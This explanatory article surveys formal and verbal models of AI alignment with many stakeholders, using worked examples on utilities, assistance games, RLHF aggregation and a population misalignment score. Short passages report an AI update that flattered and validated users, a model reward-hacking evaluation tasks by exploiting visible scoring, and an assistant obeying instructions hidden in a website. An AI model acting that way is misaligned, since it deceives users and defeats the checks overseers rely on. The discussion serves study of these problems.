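# Formal models of AI alignment with many stakeholders

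## What does it mean to align an AI system with many stakeholders?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system act in accordance with the values of some other entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Most of the early technical work considered one system serving one person, as Critch and Krueger (2020) observed in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda on how AI could threaten human survival. Deployed systems usually affect many parties, including the company that builds the system, other companies that sell services running on it, members of the public who use those services, and people who never use it. Formal models of alignment with many stakeholders start from the fact that these parties want different things. They use tools from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices,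 and from social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into decisions.

### Four parties and one letter

A letting agency might answer its tenants through a chat assistant built on a developer's language model, which the agency pays to use. A tenant kept awake by music from upstairs asks the assistant to write the neighbour a letter that is as threatening as possible. The agency wants to end the quarrel cheaply, and the developer wants to stay out of court. The neighbour, who has never used the assistant, does not want to be falsely accused.

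A *stakeholder* is any party whose interests an AI system's behaviour affects. The tenant, the agency, the developer and the neighbour are all stakeholders. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, so the assistant and the tenant are both agents. A *principal* is a party on whose behalf an agent acts. All the stakeholders here except the neighbour are principals.

Developers already distinguish principals from everybody else. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. The principals are Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on a model, and the users of those products, and the model should give weight to their instructions. For third parties, the model is asked only to give weight to their interests.

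OpenAI settles conflicts among principals with a ranking called the "chain of command", which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains. Every rule and instruction has an authority level, and the higher level takes precedence. The model refuses a user who wants help with a bomb, because a hard rule that no customer can override forbids it. It mocks a user who asks to be mocked, because the request outranks the default against abuse. The ranking determines whose instructions the assistant follows, but someone who gives none, such as a user's upstairs neighbour, has no rank. The neighbour's interests count only if somebody with higher authority has written a rule that protects people like him.

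To compare possible answers, a model needs numbers. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number showing how much a party values it. Some invented ones for the letter:

| | Tenant | Agency | Developer | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening letter | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Factual letter | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Refusal | 0 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

A *policy* is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, such as "write factual letters, and refuse if the user admits that the complaint is false". A policy is *Pareto optimal* when no other policy makes one party better off without making another worse off. Always refusing fails this test, since the factual letter is better for three parties and makes no difference to the neighbour. Both letters pass, the threatening one because any change from it would make the tenant worse off. The test therefore rules out always refusing but doesn't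 settle which letter to write. Adding up each row favours the factual letter by 25 to 13, but different people's utilities have no common unit. Multiplying the tenant's column by ten represents the same preferences, yet the threatening letter then wins by 103 to 88.

Suppose the neighbour also has an assistant, both men complain to the agency, and exaggerating helps whoever does it, whatever the other does. Then both exaggerate, and the agency stops believing either. Their strategies form an *equilibrium*, meaning that no party can gain by changing its strategy alone. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states the condition for any number of parties. In slightly simplified notation, it is Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ), where Uᵢ is party i's utility, πᵢ its policy, π₋ᵢ the policies of all the others, and π′ᵢ any policy i might switch to. Both men would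 have done better if both had kept to the facts, so an equilibrium need not be Pareto optimal.

### Writing a target down, or learning it

*Value specification* means writing down in advance the objective that an AI system should pursue. The usual problem is that the written objective leaves something out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to keep dumping and cleaning up the same dirt indefinitely. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), itself a long value specification in prose, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file. Under the same heading of "misaligned goals", it also lists an assistant that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a website. The assistant misreads its principal in the desktop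 case, but in the website case it serves someone who is not its principal.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Wiener treats "we" as a single party with a single purpose, and much of the later work does the same.

*Value learning* infers the objective from human behaviour, choices or ratings. One method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, assumes that an observed person acts optimally or nearly so, and finds a reward function that would make those actions optimal. A reward function scores each step in a course of events, and the agent tries to maximise the total, which serves as its utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify two problems with using this method directly. First, a robot that adopts the reward function of a person who wants coffee will try to get coffee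 for itself. Second, brewing coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach a robot how to make it.

In an *assistance game*, a human and a robot play for one shared reward. A parameter θ, drawn at random at the start, describes what the human wants, and only the human sees it. On each turn, both players observe the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot about θ and the robot has a reason to learn, although the rules don't require either.

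In one small example, a human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ points and each staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any mix, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, the human slightly prefers paperclips and, working alone, would make two of them, for 1.04 points against 1 point for one of each. A robot that treats this choice as expert behaviour learns only that θ is above 0.5. If it started with all values equally likely, it now estimates θ at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 points to the human. If the human makes one of each instead, they give up 0.04 points but lead the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50 points.

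Suppose the robot now serves two people, Ana and Ben, who each value a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. Ana's θ is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.3. Ninety paperclips are worth 63 to Ana and 27 to Ben, ninety staples are worth 27 to Ana and 63 to Ben, and fifty of each are worth 50 to both. All three options are Pareto optimal. Even if the robot learned both values of θ perfectly, they would not determine what it should make, because there is no longer a shared reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left to future work the problem of a robot that maximises collective utility for humans with competing objectives. They likened it to mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who may hide what they know.

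*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a standard way to train language models on human preferences. It usually has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Comparisons suit tasks that are hard to specify with a single numerical reward, as Cai and colleagues note.
2. A *reward model* learns to score answers so that the ones people picked come out higher. In the common version, the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores.
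3. The developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from the model it started as.

The score is attached to the answer and does not record who judged it. Cai and colleagues mention users who disagree over controversial social questions, some preferring directness and others the avoidance of harm and stereotypes. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters always choose the direct answer and 40 never do. The reward model fits a 60 per cent preference for directness. It would fit the same scores if all 100 raters wavered, each choosing the direct answer six times in ten. Once the developer has pooled the comparisons, the scores cannot distinguish disagreement between raters from indecision within each rater.

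In the 2022 workshop paper *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen argue that earlier work mostly described alignment in words, concentrated on value specification and learning, or assumed one agent or humanity as a unit. They ask "aligned with whom, and on what?", and one of their examples is a child who wants the smart speaker to play "Baby Shark" when the parent doesn't. Their criticism is fair to assistance games and plain RLHF, but less fair to value learning in general. A method that learns a utility function for each person and then combines them still infers what people want from what they do and say, but no longer assumes that there is only one person. Cai and colleagues write the combined objective as W = F(U₁, …, Uₙ), where F is the aggregation rule, such as a sum or a rule that favours the worst-off, and note that results depend strongly on which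 F the designer chooses.

### Whose values go in

Even with only one person, an AI system could be aligned with her instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and well informed, her interests, or her moral values. These can differ. King Midas received what he asked for but not what he intended, and a smoker's behaviour reveals a preference that conflicts with the smoker's interests.

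When a system serves many people, somebody must also decide whose behaviour or ratings it learns from, and whether malicious wishes count. More data will not settle this, since what people want and what a system ought to do are separate questions. Even if someone found the correct moral theory, they would still have to impose it on people who reasonably disagree. Political philosophers in the tradition of John Rawls therefore look for principles that people with different outlooks can each accept for their own reasons, with human rights as a common candidate, or for a fair procedure for choosing principles. Formal models mostly study the procedure and take the list of parties as given, so a large moral decision, who is on the list, is made before the model is applied.

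*AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), a post on an internet forum, describes an AI system that gives tactical advice to a platoon. The procurement office that bought it wants victory with few avoidable casualties. The system learns its preferences from the lieutenant and the sergeants, who have careers and families to think of. The ordinary soldiers have their own agendas, and the civilians nearby may have no representation. More generally, the post argues that alignment researchers tend to imagine either a single user or all of humanity, while most systems serve some group in between, such as a family of five with a household robot.

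One commenter replied that some improvements to the world would please almost everyone, and that an aligned AI need only make those. Critch and Krueger similarly suggest that people may agree more easily on what counts as misalignment than on what counts as alignment, because nearly everyone considers some outcomes, especially human extinction, worse than the status quo. That seems right for catastrophes, but it gives the letting agency's assistant very little help with its letter.

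### From one human to several

Critch and Krueger organise their agenda around *delegation* because they find the word "alignment" tolerably clear only for one human and one system. They distinguish four cases, always counting the humans first:

- **Single/single:** one tenant asks one assistant for a letter, and nobody else matters.
- **Single/multi:** one landlord runs one system for repairs and another for rents.
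- **Multi/single:** the tenant, the agency and the developer share one assistant.
- **Multi/multi:** the tenant and the neighbour each have an assistant, and the assistants deal with each other.

An institution can stand in for a single human if it is united enough internally, though Critch and Krueger leave open how united it must be. They use "stakeholders" for the people who delegate, who are principals in the vocabulary above. The neighbour without an assistant appears in none of the four cases.

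Using several AI systems creates its own problems. Shutting them all down at once may be dangerous even if shutting down any one of them is safe, much as a hospital can spare one doctor for a day but not all of them. With only one human, though, there is still a single set of wishes to judge the result by. Several of the questions in Critch and Krueger arise only with several humans. How should a system plan for people who disagree about facts as well as aims? Does a shutdown require everyone's consent, or can any one overseer order it? Where can a committee discuss switching the system off without the system learning of it? How can one party examine a system that another party owns while respecting the owner's privacy?

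Critch and Krueger expect the single/single case to be short-lived. Once one person can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of control, its creators may disagree about how to use it, and both its creators and their rivals will have reasons to make more systems like it. Whether this calls for technical work in advance is debatable. Optimists can cite the Montreal Protocol, which countries signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists found that CFCs damage the ozone layer. The stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which competing firms' trading algorithms interacted badly, is a reason for pessimism. Critch and Krueger don't predict which way things will go, but they recommend preparing anyway. The flash crash looks like the closer analogy, since software that acts for rival owners does not leave 14 years to negotiate a treaty. Many-human cases already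 exist, as Anthropic and OpenAI both write rules for models that answer to several principals at once.

### Four separate tasks

Models of the many-party case attempt different jobs, and success at one may be no help with another.

*Measuring conflict* means quantifying how much the parties' goals clash, for example with a misalignment score based on the chance that two randomly drawn agents want incompatible things. Such a score can show that Ana and Ben disagree, but it doesn't determine what the robot should make.

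Choosing a policy requires deciding how to combine Ana's and Ben's utilities. If the robot adds them with equal weight, it makes fifty of each item, for a total utility of 100, compared with 90 for either alternative. Somebody has to defend both adding the utilities and weighting them equally.

*Eliciting honest information* becomes a problem once the robot relies on what people tell it. Suppose it asks each person for a θ and maximises the sum of the reported utilities. If Ana reports 0.9 instead of 0.7, the average report rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the robot switches to ninety paperclips. Ana's true utility rises from 50 to 63, while Ben's falls to 27. Ben can restore the fifty-fifty split by reporting 0.1, but then both reports are false. In the original assistance game, nobody had a reason to misreport, because the human and the robot shared one payoff.

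*Sustaining cooperation* remains a problem even when everyone has been honest and knows which outcome is best. The tenant and the neighbour may both see that factual letters would serve them better than exaggerated ones, and may even agree to write only factual letters. Each still gains by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it, so both need a reason to keep it, such as the prospect of further dealings or an agency that penalises false complaints.

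## What can verbal accounts of the alignment problem explain and predict?

Most writing about alignment contains no equations. A verbal, or qualitative, account explains in ordinary language what alignment is or why it fails, without quantities from which a reader could calculate an answer. These accounts range from one-line definitions to detailed theories of delegation. The better ones explain a good deal but predict much less.

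### A definition, a story and a theory

On the standard definition, an AI system is aligned if it acts in accordance with human intentions or values. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that this definition "underdetermines" the problem, because it leaves open which values and whose. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in for them.

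The story of King Midas, who asks that everything he touches turn to gold and then cannot eat, provides a mechanism, which the definition lacks. Critch and Krueger quote Norbert Wiener's industrial version, in which an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a stock of bottles that nobody will buy. Like the vacuum robot, the factory pursues a stated goal that leaves something out. A less productive factory would have left the owner with fewer unsold bottles, so the story also implies that a flawed goal does more damage in a more capable machine.

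LaCroix offers a fuller theory, which borrows the principal-agent framework from economics. The framework covers any case in which one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, as shareholders do to managers and citizens to their representatives. Much of the trouble comes from what the principal cannot see. *Moral hazard* is the problem of hidden action. Once a letting agency has switched on its chat assistant, it can see the letters the assistant writes but not whether the assistant checked the tenant's story first. *Adverse selection* is the problem of hidden information before the deal. An agency choosing between two assistants cannot tell which is prone to inventing facts. *Non-verifiability* means that the agency can see that a letter was careless but cannot prove it to a court.

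Between humans, conflicting aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. A principal who knows everything the agent knows can, in theory, write a contract that makes even a selfish agent serve her, while an agent who shares her aims can still do the wrong thing when one of them lacks information. LaCroix argues that with AI, a faulty objective is enough by itself to cause a problem, and that nobody can specify an objective completely.

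LaCroix therefore places misalignment on three axes. The *objectives* axis concerns how well the system's formal goal captures what its principals want. The *information* axis concerns how well the principals can observe and check what the system does. The *principals* axis concerns whose interests count, and LaCroix uses "principals" broadly enough to include outsiders such as the tenant's neighbour. Progress on one axis doesn't guarantee progress on the others.

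Predictive policing involves all three. A police department wants less crime and buys software that uses past arrests to predict where crime will occur. Arrests are a better measure of where the police have been than of where crimes happen, so the objective is wrong. The residents of heavily policed districts cannot inspect or correct the model, and the department, not the residents, decides what it is for. More patrols produce more arrests, which raise the predicted crime in those districts and lead to more patrols. This account explains the problem and implies, for instance, that making the software better at predicting arrests would not help the residents.

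### How much, for whom, and where the line falls

Critch and Krueger proposed a threshold between "not very well aligned" and "misaligned" for AI powerful enough to transform the Earth in ways that humanity could not stop. They call such a system misaligned if its deployment would leave humans unable to survive. They accept that other contexts may need a different threshold. Theirs is clear, but it would not count an assistant as misaligned for sending false accusations to half the households in a city.

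Kierans and colleagues complain that most earlier work treats misalignment as a property of the whole system, often one that it simply has or lacks. LaCroix avoids this mistake by asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs. Those are better questions, but the framework's three axes have no scale, so it cannot be used to determine whether a system is aligned enough.

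LaCroix concludes that measuring degrees of misalignment is impossible in principle once objectives are complex enough. Measuring how far a system falls short of the true objective would require a formal version of that objective, and a developer who had one would use it to build a better system. The conclusion seems too strong, because a measure can be too slow or expensive for training and still be good enough for checking. The letting agency could pay a housing lawyer to read a hundred of its assistant's letters each year and count the ones that should not have been sent. The lawyer's opinion is also an imperfect proxy for what everyone wants, but it is a better one than the assistant's training score, so it would be useful to know how far the two differ.

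Questions of degree become harder when people disagree. Suppose that a government is choosing between two policies for an AI system, with these effects on the people it governs:

| | 60% of people | 40% of people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | +10 | −8 | 2.8 |
| Policy Y | +2 | +2 | 2 |

X has the higher average, since 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8, and would win a vote by 60 to 40. Y is better for the worst-off, who get 2 instead of −8. "Aligned with humanity" could refer to any of these three standards, so two people who both want an AI system aligned with humanity could choose opposite policies.

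The choice of population matters as much as the choice of rule. If the 40 per cent never use the system and the developer surveys only users, everyone surveyed gets 10 from X, so X wins under all three rules.

Writing the case down also shows when the verdicts change. Let *p* be the share of people who gain from X. The average for X is 10*p* − 8(1 − *p*), or 18*p* − 8, which exceeds Y's average of 2 only if *p* is above five-ninths, about 56 per cent. If 53 per cent gain, X still wins the vote but loses on the average, by 1.54 to 2. Under the worst-off rule, Y wins if even one person loses from X. The arithmetic shows that somebody has to choose a rule, but not which rule is right. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *General Alignment Has Hit a Ceiling; Edge Alignment Must Be Taken Seriously* that standard training methods in effect favour the average and push minority views aside.

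Verbal accounts also rarely show which changes to a system would make things worse. LaCroix warns that including more principals can make the objective harder to define, and that a better objective may require methods that make the system harder to understand. Either change could therefore help or do harm, and LaCroix's framework provides no way to tell which.

The verbal account of the policing example omits a detail that can change the outcome. Suppose two districts have equal crime, and a department has 60 officers in the north and 40 in the south, each making one arrest a week. If the department divides its officers in proportion to last year's arrests, the split stays at 60 to 40, which is unfair but stable. If it moves ten officers each year to whichever district had more arrests, the south has no police after four years. "The police go where the arrests were" describes both departments.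 LaCroix writes that the cycle compounds misalignment over time, but whether it does depends on how the department allocates its officers.

### The flattering chatbot

The Midas story implies that a system trained on a flawed reward will exploit the flaw, and this has happened many times. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model more sycophantic, flattering users but also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

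OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. Anyone who remembered the story of Midas could have guessed that a model trained on approval might learn to flatter. But OpenAI needed to know how much weight it could give the button signal before it did harm, and the Midas story contains nothing about that.

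The verbal account also does not identify who is harmed. OpenAI said afterwards that it had learned how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. Some testers had found the model slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but OpenAI released the update because users rated it well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. A model can evidently please most of the users who rate it while giving bad advice to someone in distress. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default cannot capture every preference.

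LaCroix's three axes fit the case well. The buttons were a poor proxy, OpenAI's tests before release missed the behaviour, and the users who clicked were not always the ones at risk. But the axes would have fitted just as well if the update had made the model rude. In *Strategic Ambiguity in the Social Sciences*, Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Smaldino describe two ways a vague theory can seem to gain support. In "theory stretching", a scientist reads the claim broadly enough to cover data it was never about. In "post-hoc precision", the scientist reads it narrowly, so it appears to match the data exactly.

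This is not much of an objection to a framework that LaCroix intends mainly for diagnosis. It matters more for its one forecast, the "scaling hypothesis". LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as AI systems become more general, more widely deployed and answerable to a more diverse set of stakeholders. The main contrast case is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, which has a narrow task and few direct stakeholders and has been comparatively easy to align. The hypothesis is plausible, but it is hard to see what evidence could count against it. A test would need some way to tell how well aligned the general systems are, and LaCroix holds that no such measure can exist for complex objectives.

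How often systems exploit a flawed reward varies greatly, even for one model. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, describes tests of OpenAI's o3 on two collections of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST. Reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests that the scoring was easier to bypass on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model differed between the two collections.

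A small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, found reward hacking in all 10 runs of one task. Clarifying the instructions did not help, but adding a more situational instruction reduced the count to 3 in 10. Someone who knew the Midas story would have expected some cheating in all these tests, but could not have used it to predict the factor of 43 or which instruction would work. A formal model would not have supplied those numbers either without measurements of how AI models behave under such conditions.

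### Whether to write the model down

Prediction may be the wrong standard. Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, points out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes without giving the time and place of the next one, and lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model. One is to find out what data to collect. Physicists, for example, looked for radio waves only because Maxwell's equations implied that they existed.

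Epstein's main argument is that everyone is already a modeller. Anybody who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is running an implicit model, with hidden assumptions that nobody has checked for consistency. With an explicit model, other people can change an assumption and see what happens, or vary the numbers over a wide range to find thresholds, such as the five-ninths at which policy X stops winning on the average.

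*How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science*, by Guest and Martin, illustrates the danger of leaving a model in one's head with a pizzeria's offer of two 12-inch pizzas for the price of one 18-inch. The single pizza is bigger, at 254 square inches against 226. When somebody posted this on Twitter, many people were surprised or refused to believe it, because they had been counting pizzas instead of using the formula for the area of a circle, which they had all learned at school. Writing out the formula also reveals what it ignores, so a customer who cares more about crust can use a different one. Smaldino makes the related point that the same verbal model is consistent with many different specifications of the parts and their relationships, as in the example of the two police departments.

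The best reply comes from psychology, where a similar argument has been going on for years. Oude Maatman (2025), in *Psychology’s Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, accepts that formal models are useful but denies that they are necessary or sufficient for a testable theory. Biologists predicted that DNA is a double helix, which was a bold claim about what exists and what shape it has. Oude Maatman counts this as a risky prediction that needed no formalisation. Precise predictions, meanwhile, are of little use without a valid way to measure the thing in question. Someone who studies the brightness of stars by looking at Christmas lights on the ceiling learns nothing about stars, even if the answer happens to be right. Researchers first have to work out what a measurement refers to, and that work is verbal.

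Alignment research looks vulnerable to this criticism. Ahmed and colleagues found that most papers on value alignment never define values, and replacing the word with a letter in an equation will not improve those papers. The history also favours starting with words, since Wiener described the problem of badly stated goals in 1960 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built their assistance game only in 2016. However, the game showed that a person might make one paperclip fewer in order to teach a robot what they want, which the story of King Midas does not suggest.

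A model built too early can also look more scientific than it is. Stark (2023), in *Pay no attention to the model behind the curtain*, calls models "ungrounded" when they have little or no scientific connection to what they are supposed to explain. Kierans and colleagues come close to this in an example about a shop, its customer and its recommendation software. They calculate a misalignment score of 0.09 for groceries and 0.42 for household goods, where the software pushes late-night impulse buys. But they assigned every input themselves, so the example illustrates how to do the calculation and provides no evidence about shops. For household goods, they set the conflict between the customer's goal and the software's at 0.9. Lowering that one figure to 0.5 reduces the household score from 0.42 to 0.32. Groceries still have the lower score, but only because Kierans and colleagues set the conflict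 between every pair of grocery goals at 0.1.

The figures for policies X and Y are equally invented, but the conclusion drawn from them, that different policies can be best on average, for the majority and for the worst-off, holds for many other figures. A reader who thinks 0.9 is too high for the shop can also replace it and recalculate, which would be impossible if the paper had only called the conflict "serious".

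## How can misalignment in a population be measured?

Kierans and colleagues measure misalignment as the probability that two agents drawn at random from a group have incompatible goals. They adapted their formula from a measure of public controversy that Dori-Hacohen had developed with two other computer scientists. The 2022 workshop paper replaced opinions with goals and allowed the population to include AI systems. The full version, published at AAAI in 2025, also accounts for how much each agent cares about its goals.

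### Two people and a topic

Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan, in *Modeling Controversy within Populations*, argue that controversy depends on the population, whereas computer scientists who study it have usually treated it as a single quantity for the whole world. Climate change, for example, divides American adults but hardly divides scientists. The paper defines "contention" as the chance that two people picked at random from a given population hold conflicting stances on a topic.

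In the simplest version, each person holds one stance or none, and any two different stances conflict. Then

contention = Σ 2GᵢGⱼ / N²

where N is the number of people in the population, Gᵢ and Gⱼ are the numbers who hold stances i and j, and the sum runs over every pair of different stances. The 2 is there because either person could come first. Dividing by N² allows the same person to come up twice, which makes almost no difference in a large population.

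In the 2016 Brexit referendum, 51.9 per cent of voters chose to leave the European Union and 48.1 per cent chose to remain. Contention among voters was therefore 2 × 0.519 × 0.481, or 0.499. The maximum for two stances is 0.5, because half of all pairs agree even in an evenly split country. Jang and colleagues divide by this maximum, so Brexit scores 1.00 on their final scale.

People without a stance conflict with nobody, so including them lowers measured contention. *Is Climate Change Controversial?* (Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, reports that contention over the 2016 US presidential election was 0.89 among voters but 0.31 among everyone eligible to vote, about 41 per cent of whom did not vote.

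Contention alone does not separate serious disputes from silly ones. In 2015, people disagreed online about whether a dress in a photograph was black and blue or white and gold. An online poll gave the question a contention of 0.88, not far below the score for Brexit. Jang and colleagues therefore multiply contention by "importance", the share of the population that the topic affects. They tested the model on opinion polls, tweets and Wikipedia articles.

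### From stances to goals

Kierans and colleagues kept the random pair and changed most of the rest:

| | Contention model | Misalignment model |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the population | People | People and AI systems |
| What each member holds | A stance on a topic | A goal in a problem area |
| Conflict between two positions | In practice, 0 or 1 | Any value from 0 to 1 |
| Importance | Share of people affected | A weight for each agent in each area |
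| Random pair | May be the same person twice | Always two different agents |
| Several topics | A separate figure for each | An average over all areas |
| Scale | Divided by the maximum | Left as it is |

Measuring misalignment by goals instead of stances lets us include software. A shop's recommendation system may have the goal of maximizing the total at checkout, even though it has no opinion about impulse buying.

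A *problem area* is a set of related facts about the world that agents can have preferences about, and on which their goals may conflict. If a family is choosing where to eat, the area might include the price and the cuisine. Kierans and colleagues admit in a 2024 draft that it is hard to define rigorously how facts should be grouped into areas, although people can easily do it by intuition.

The idea of graded conflict came partly from earlier work. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues had suggested values between 0 and 1 for stances that lie along a spectrum. The general formula of Jang and colleagues already included a probability that two stances conflict, but they worked out only the case in which that probability is 1.

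### Building the score

Suppose ten households share a block of flats, and the problem area is noise at night. Six households want quiet from ten o'clock, three want it from midnight, and one has no view. In the model, each agent has at most one goal per area, all agents are equally likely to be drawn, and an agent without a goal conflicts with nobody.

Ten households make 45 pairs. If the two goals are mutually exclusive, each of the six households conflicts with each of the three, which makes 18 conflicting pairs. The score is 18/45, or 0.4.

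An AI system counts as one more agent. If the landlord installs a monitor that reports any noise after ten, there are 55 pairs and 21 conflicts, so the score falls slightly to 0.38. With a monitor that reports noise only after midnight, there are 24 conflicts and the score rises to 0.44. The landlord can compare the two scores to see which setting produces less conflict, but most of each score comes from disagreements the households already had with one another.

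Two goals can conflict partially. For example, the block could settle on eleven as a compromise between ten o'clock and midnight. The conflict *c* between two goals is the probability that they are incompatible, from 0 for goals that fit together perfectly to 1 for goals that exclude each other. A goal never conflicts with itself. If *c* is 0.5 for the two bedtimes, the original ten households score 0.2 instead of 0.4.

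Agents also differ in how much they care about each area. An agent's *weight* in an area ranges from 0 for complete indifference to 1 for the greatest possible concern. Kierans and colleagues multiply the conflict between two agents by the geometric mean of their weights, √(w₁w₂). If the early sleepers have a weight of 0.9 and the late ones 0.4, the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, and the score falls again, from 0.2 to 0.12.

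The geometric mean is zero whenever either weight is zero. Under the ordinary average, which the 2024 draft used, a household that cared passionately and one that did not care at all would average 0.5 and appear to be in conflict. The geometric mean avoids this, which is consistent with the model's treatment of zero weight as equivalent to having no goal.

A 2023 version of the workshop paper divided by the total importance that agents attach to their goals, so the score stays the same if every agent cares half as much. The 2025 formula halves the score in that case, so a conflict over the same goals scores higher when the agents care more about them.

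For one problem area *p* and *n* agents, the whole calculation is

M(p) = [2 / n(n − 1)] × Σ c(gᵢ, gⱼ) √(wᵢwⱼ)

where gᵢ is the goal of agent i in that area, wᵢ is its weight there, and the sum counts each pair of agents once. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so M(p) is simply the average weighted conflict per pair. The overall score is the average of M(p) over all the problem areas:

M = [M(1) + M(2) + … + M(m)] / m

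This last average counts every area equally, so an area that people care about more can raise the total only through the weights. Kierans and colleagues considered making each agent's weights add up to 1, which would have forced agents to divide a fixed amount of concern among the areas. They dropped the idea because the score then depended more on the number of areas than on the agents' priorities.

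### Why an even split does not score 1

With mutually exclusive goals and full weights, the score is highest when the goals are equally common. If one agent moves from a group of *a* agents to a smaller group of *b*, it stops conflicting with the *b* members of the new group and starts conflicting with the *a* − 1 members left in the old one. Its conflicts with any third group stay the same, so the total rises whenever *a* − 1 is greater than *b*. Repeating such moves raises the total until the groups are as equal in size as possible.

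Now suppose that *n* agents divide equally among *k* goals, so each goal has *n*/*k* supporters. Draw one agent. Of the *n* − 1 who remain, *n* − *n*/*k* hold a different goal, so the chance of a conflict is

(n − n/k) / (n − 1) = [(k − 1)/k] × [n/(n − 1)]

In a large population, *n*/(*n* − 1) is almost exactly 1, so the maximum score is about (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is 0.5 for two goals, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.8 for five. A country split evenly into two hostile camps scores only 0.5, because half of all pairs are on the same side.

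Small groups can score higher. Six agents in two equal camps score 0.6, and two agents with opposite goals score 1 because the only pair that can be drawn is in conflict. Jang and colleagues would remove these differences by dividing by the maximum. Kierans and colleagues mention that option but do not use it, so a score of 0.5 is high for a population with two goals but moderate for one with ten.

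### The customer, the shop and the software

In the 2024 draft's version of the shopping example, the customer is a working parent who orders groceries on a large retailer's app and collects them by car. The retailer's recommendation software brings up the usual items and suggests meals. Late one night after a holiday, it recommends one clearance item after another, and the tired customer buys a lot of decorations. When they arrive, the customer regrets the purchase and returns them.

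The published version gives each agent a goal and a weight in two areas. For groceries, the customer wants convenience at a low price (weight 0.8), the retailer wants higher net profit (0.9) and the software is meant to maximise the value of the basket at checkout (1.0). For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying (0.6), the retailer wants to clear its stock (0.7) and the software's goal is the same (1.0). In the table, the first number in each calculation is the conflict between the two goals.

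| Pair | Groceries | Household goods |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.1 × √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.085 | 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.324 |
| Customer and software | 0.1 × √(0.8 × 1.0) = 0.089 | 0.9 × √(0.6 × 1.0) = 0.697 |
| Retailer and software | 0.1 × √(0.9 × 1.0) = 0.095 | 0.3 × √(0.7 × 1.0) = 0.251 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.42 |

The mean score of the two areas is 0.26. The weights lower the score for household goods, which would be 0.57 if all three agents cared as much as possible. Since each agent has its own goal, the highest possible score in either area is 1.

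The retailer's interests conflict with its software's objective, in a small case of reward hacking. The software counts a sale at checkout, before the customer can return anything, while the retailer pays for shipping, loses money on the return and may lose the customer too.

The customer and the software are nearly aligned over groceries, with a misalignment score of 0.089, but badly misaligned over household goods, at 0.697. A single verdict on whether the software is "aligned with the customer" would hide this difference, as the overall score does, so a retailer that wanted to know what to fix would need to look at each area separately.

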